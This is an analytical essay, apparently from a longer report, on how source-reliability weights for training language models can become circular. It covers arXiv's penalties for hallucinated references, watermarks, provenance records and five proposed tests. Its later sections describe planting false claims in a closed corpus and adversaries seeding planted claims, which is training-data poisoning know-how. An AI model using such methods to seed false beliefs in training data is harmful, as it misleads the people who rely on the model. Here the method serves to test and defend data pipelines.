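A measure of the tool's success could also easily be circular. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023) calculates an article's "reference risk" as the share of sentences citing sources that Wikipedia's editors have listed as problematic. This helps track how editors apply their own standards. But deleting references to listed sites lowers the score by definition, and citing an unlisted farm doesn't raise it. To find out whether the articles became more accurate, evaluators would have to check a random sample of their claims.

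Domain ratings extend the same idea from a blocklist to a scale, and they become circular when raters use one another's scores. Suppose a site deserves 0.5 but the first rater gives it 0.9. The second would have given it 0.5, but averages that with the first rating and publishes 0.7. The third has no opinion and publishes the average of the other two, 0.8. A service that averages all three scores gets 0.8. If the second and third raters had judged the site independently and correctly, the average would have been 0.63. If the first rater later corrects its score to 0.5, the combined score falls only to 0.67 until the others update theirs.

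Ratings from language models may have the same problem in a form that is harder to trace. A model can rate millions of domains cheaply, but its training data probably includes published ratings of the better-known ones, so its agreement with those ratings is weak confirmation. The check proposed here is to show the model new pages from domains that content farms bought after its training data was collected, and ask it to rate those domains. If its ratings still match the previous owners' reputations, it is reproducing what its training data said about the sites.

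### Penalties for authors

In May 2026 arXiv began threatening authors with a one-year ban if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what a language model wrote for them. Tay lists the examples given, which are hallucinated references and chatbot comments or placeholder data left in the text. After the ban, arXiv will take an author's papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the policy in a thread on X rather than on a formal arXiv page, and also explained it to Nature. The Next Web calls it the first formal penalty of its kind from a major preprint platform.

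The choice of evidence is sensible because anyone can check whether a reference exists, although the audits show that the check has to be careful. Catching people is harder. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts welcome the ban but warn that it may be impossible to police at scale. Zhao and colleagues estimate that most hallucinated references got past arXiv's moderators before the ban.

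The moderators also have more to read. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that these led to almost 9,000 support tickets. On 1 October arXiv tightened its limit on how often people can submit, and called this a stopgap. According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October. The increase doesn't show that the limit failed, because there might have been more papers without it.

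An earlier arXiv rule shows how a penalty can miss most AI-generated papers. The archive stopped accepting unpublished review papers in computer science because so many seemed to be AI-generated. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) confirmed that AI text was more common in reviews than in other papers. But because there are far more non-review papers, the estimated number of AI-generated ones was almost six times the number of AI-generated reviews. The rule could also remove half of the papers in the Computers and Society subfield.

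The ban on hallucinated references is similarly limited, because it covers only one kind of citation error. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) cites a review of 15 studies in which 14.5% of citations misreported their sources, most of them seriously. That is about 37 times the rate of hallucinated references that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv, although the two figures come from different literatures.

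Authors can avoid most invented references by using one of the academic search tools designed to prevent them. Tay checked 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, with a verification service and found none invented. The tools' design is a better argument for them than this result, because the sample is too small to prove much. At arXiv's estimated rate of 0.39%, a random set of 100 references would contain no invented ones about two-thirds of the time.

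Researchers could test whether the ban works by repeating Zhao and colleagues' audit. If the share of hallucinated references fell on arXiv after May 2026 but not on bioRxiv or SSRN, the ban would be a likely cause. If it fell on all three, better models would be a more likely cause.

### Watermarks, records and old archives

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a language model puts into its text. In a simple version, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half at each word, and the model picks more often from one half. A person writing 200 words would pick from the favoured half about 100 times, give or take 7, so a text that does so 140 times almost certainly didn't get there by chance. Readers don't seem to mind watermarks. When Google tried one on its Gemini chatbot, users rated the marked and unmarked text equally good across 20 million responses.

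But the pattern fades when someone rewrites the text. If a person or another model replaces half of the words, the expected count drops to 120, and about one human-written text in 350 would reach that by chance. Among a billion human-written pages, that would be nearly three million false positives. Developers of open models don't have to include a watermark, and users of watermarked models may switch to ones without. A watermark can therefore help a developer keep its own output out of its next training set, but a missing watermark is weak evidence of who wrote a page, and a watermarked page isn't necessarily wrong.

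A provenance record logs where a text came from, including who wrote it, when, and from what sources. It addresses circular reporting more directly, because it would show when a newspaper took a claim from Wikipedia. But it only works if somebody fills it in honestly.

Scholarly publishing already has large-scale records of this kind, and people have falsified them. When a publisher registers a paper with Crossref, it can also submit the paper's reference list. *Detection of metadata manipulations* (2025) looks for "sneaked" references, which appear in the registered list but not in the paper. One paper from April 2024 had gained 6,059 undue citations this way. The researchers could still rely on each DOI's creation date, because Crossref records that itself.

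Web archives from before 2022, which Visokay and colleagues used to test their detectors, are a simpler safeguard because hardly any of their text can come from a chatbot. A developer could give old text more weight in training, but it would contain nothing about later events and would still include older mistakes, such as the toaster hoax. Old archives are most useful for checking dates, because a page saved in 2015 can't have copied an edit from 2019.

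### Adding copies

All these remedies try to keep bad text out. A developer who weights sources by reliability also needs to know whether the weights are circular, and five tests would help. The tests rest mostly on reasoning from the arithmetic of copying, though researchers have tried parts of some of them.

The easiest test is to add copies of a source and see whether the answers change, which they shouldn't. Nobody needs to know the right answers to run this test.

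In the earlier example, three of the eight websites belong to independent researchers who are each right 80% of the time, and the other five are copies of an almanac that is right 60% of the time. Adding seven copies of one researcher's site makes eight identical sites, which outnumber the other seven.

| How the program weights the sites | Right before | Right after | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
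| Equal votes, with or without later grading by agreement | 60% | 80% | 44% |
| Anchor claims | 80% | 80% | 23% |
| Copies merged, anchor claims | 89.6% | 89.6% | None |

With equal votes, the copied researcher now decides every question instead of the almanac. Accuracy rises, but only because the copied source happened to be a good one. The second row is more worrying because almost a quarter of the answers changed while accuracy stayed exactly the same, so an ordinary test score would not reveal the change. The program used to follow the almanac whenever the researchers disagreed. It now always follows one researcher, and three extra copies would have been enough to cause this.

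A program that ignored every new source would also pass this test, so the test needs a control. The control adds a fourth independent researcher who is also right 80% of the time. The program in the last row should then change about 8% of its answers and be right 91.1% of the time.

Dong and colleagues did something similar when they simulated groups of copiers planting false answers. Their results suggest that the added copies should be disguised, because exact ones are easy to catch. To run this test on a language model, developers would train one model with the copies and one without. They would also need two models trained on the same data in different orders, to see how many answers change by chance.

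### Checking weights against observation

The second test compares each source's weight with its accuracy on anchor claims. Each anchor claim should trace back to somebody who observed the fact or made the record, such as the clerk who filed the bridge contract. Wikipedia can't be the anchor, since many of the sources will have copied it. In a scientific paper, only the results can serve as an anchor. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* notes that a paper's background section usually refers to earlier studies, while its results section gives its own findings.

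Researchers have tried this on a small scale. For example, Dong and colleagues checked their bookstore results against book covers. Among the eight websites, ten anchor claims would be enough to disprove the almanac's perfect score 99% of the time.

The obvious objection is that anchor claims are scarce and cluster in easy subjects. We can use archives to settle construction dates and election results, but rarely nicknames. Suppose that four-fifths of a farm's claims are on easy subjects, where it is right 99% of the time because it copies official records. The rest are on obscure subjects, where it is right half the time. If we used anchors only from the easy subjects, we would estimate its accuracy at 99%, when the true figure is about 89%.

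This objection applies when testers judge sources on whatever answers are already available. It is much weaker if the tester first draws claims at random from everything the source has published and only then tries to trace them. A random sample of 50 of the farm's claims would include at least two false ones 98% of the time, compared with 9% of the time for a source that really is 99% accurate.

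The tester won't be able to trace some of the 50 claims, and should report those instead of replacing them with easier ones. If 30 claims are right, 2 are wrong and 18 can't be traced, the error rate in the sample is between 4% and 40%. A range that wide is a good reason not to give the source a high weight.

Nobody could do this for every website. But only 85 publishers owned the French sites that Next found in Google Discover's top 1,000, so 50 claims from each would mean 4,250 checks. A company that trains language models could easily do that many, though it would be a lot of work for volunteers.

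A small sample often misses claims planted by a patient adversary. If one claim in a hundred is planted, 50 checks will miss every planted claim about 60% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding at least one takes about 300 checks. The tester would do better to concentrate on claims where the source has most of the weight, since a planted claim is of little use to a farm if better sources outweigh it.

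### Waiting for the answer

A source can't copy an answer that doesn't exist yet. The developers could freeze the weights on a set date, save each source's answers to open questions, and score the sources once the correct answers are known. For instance, local sites may disagree in March about when the Marrowick Bridge will reopen, and the council's records will show the actual date in the autumn. This proposal is based only on reasoning.

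Freezing the weights before the event prevents a source from gaining weight afterward just by repeating the official result along with everyone else. Saving the pages preserves the original text in case publishers edit it later. If the frozen weights treat the almanac as 99% accurate and it gets only 30 of 50 new questions right, its weight is too high.

The drawback is that predicting when a bridge will open is a different skill from reporting what happened there, and many careful sources never make predictions. It would help to include questions about the past that new evidence will settle, such as what government files due for release contain. Some claims, such as what a person's nickname was, may never be settled.

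### Removing a family of sources

Sources form a family if they share an origin, such as an owner, a language model or a Wikipedia article. Removing a whole family and recalculating the other sources' weights shows how much those weights depend on it.

When the program grades the eight websites by agreement, each researcher scores 56%. Without the five copies of the almanac, each scores 84%, because the program now compares the researchers only with one another. Removing one researcher instead leaves the other two at 56%. So the copies, rather than the researchers' own work, caused the low scores. The almanac keeps its perfect score even without all three researchers, which shows that they had no influence on it.

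Large changes in scores after a removal show that the scores depended on what was removed, but not which side is right. If the almanac had been right 95% of the time, the researchers' scores would also have jumped when it was removed. The researchers would need anchor claims to tell which side was right. With language models, a practical problem is that removing a family of sources from the training data means training again. A developer could do this with small models first, although a larger model might use the sources differently.

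### Planting an error

The most direct test of a loop is to put a known error into a closed collection of text, let the system run for several rounds, and see whether the error gains or loses weight. The collection should be closed because an error on the open web can mislead people, as bixonimania did. In each round, the developers would train a model, use it to regrade the sources, add some of its output to the collection, and record the probability it gives to the false claim. Yu and colleagues added misleading pages to a private search collection, but they ran no further rounds and didn't adjust any weights.

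This result can be mistaken for self-correction. Suppose someone plants an error on one researcher's site in the example, and the other seven sites give the correct answer. The error starts with an eighth of the weight, or 12.5%. After the program grades the sites by agreement and weights them in proportion, the researcher's share falls to 8.4%, and so does the error's. A true claim that only this researcher had discovered would lose the same amount.

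The developers should therefore plant true claims along with the false ones, matched for subject, wording and number of copies, and put some of each in the largest family. If the program grades by agreement, a claim in the almanac gains weight whether it is true or false. To correct errors, a system has to treat true and false claims differently, which requires some information that didn't come from counting the sources.
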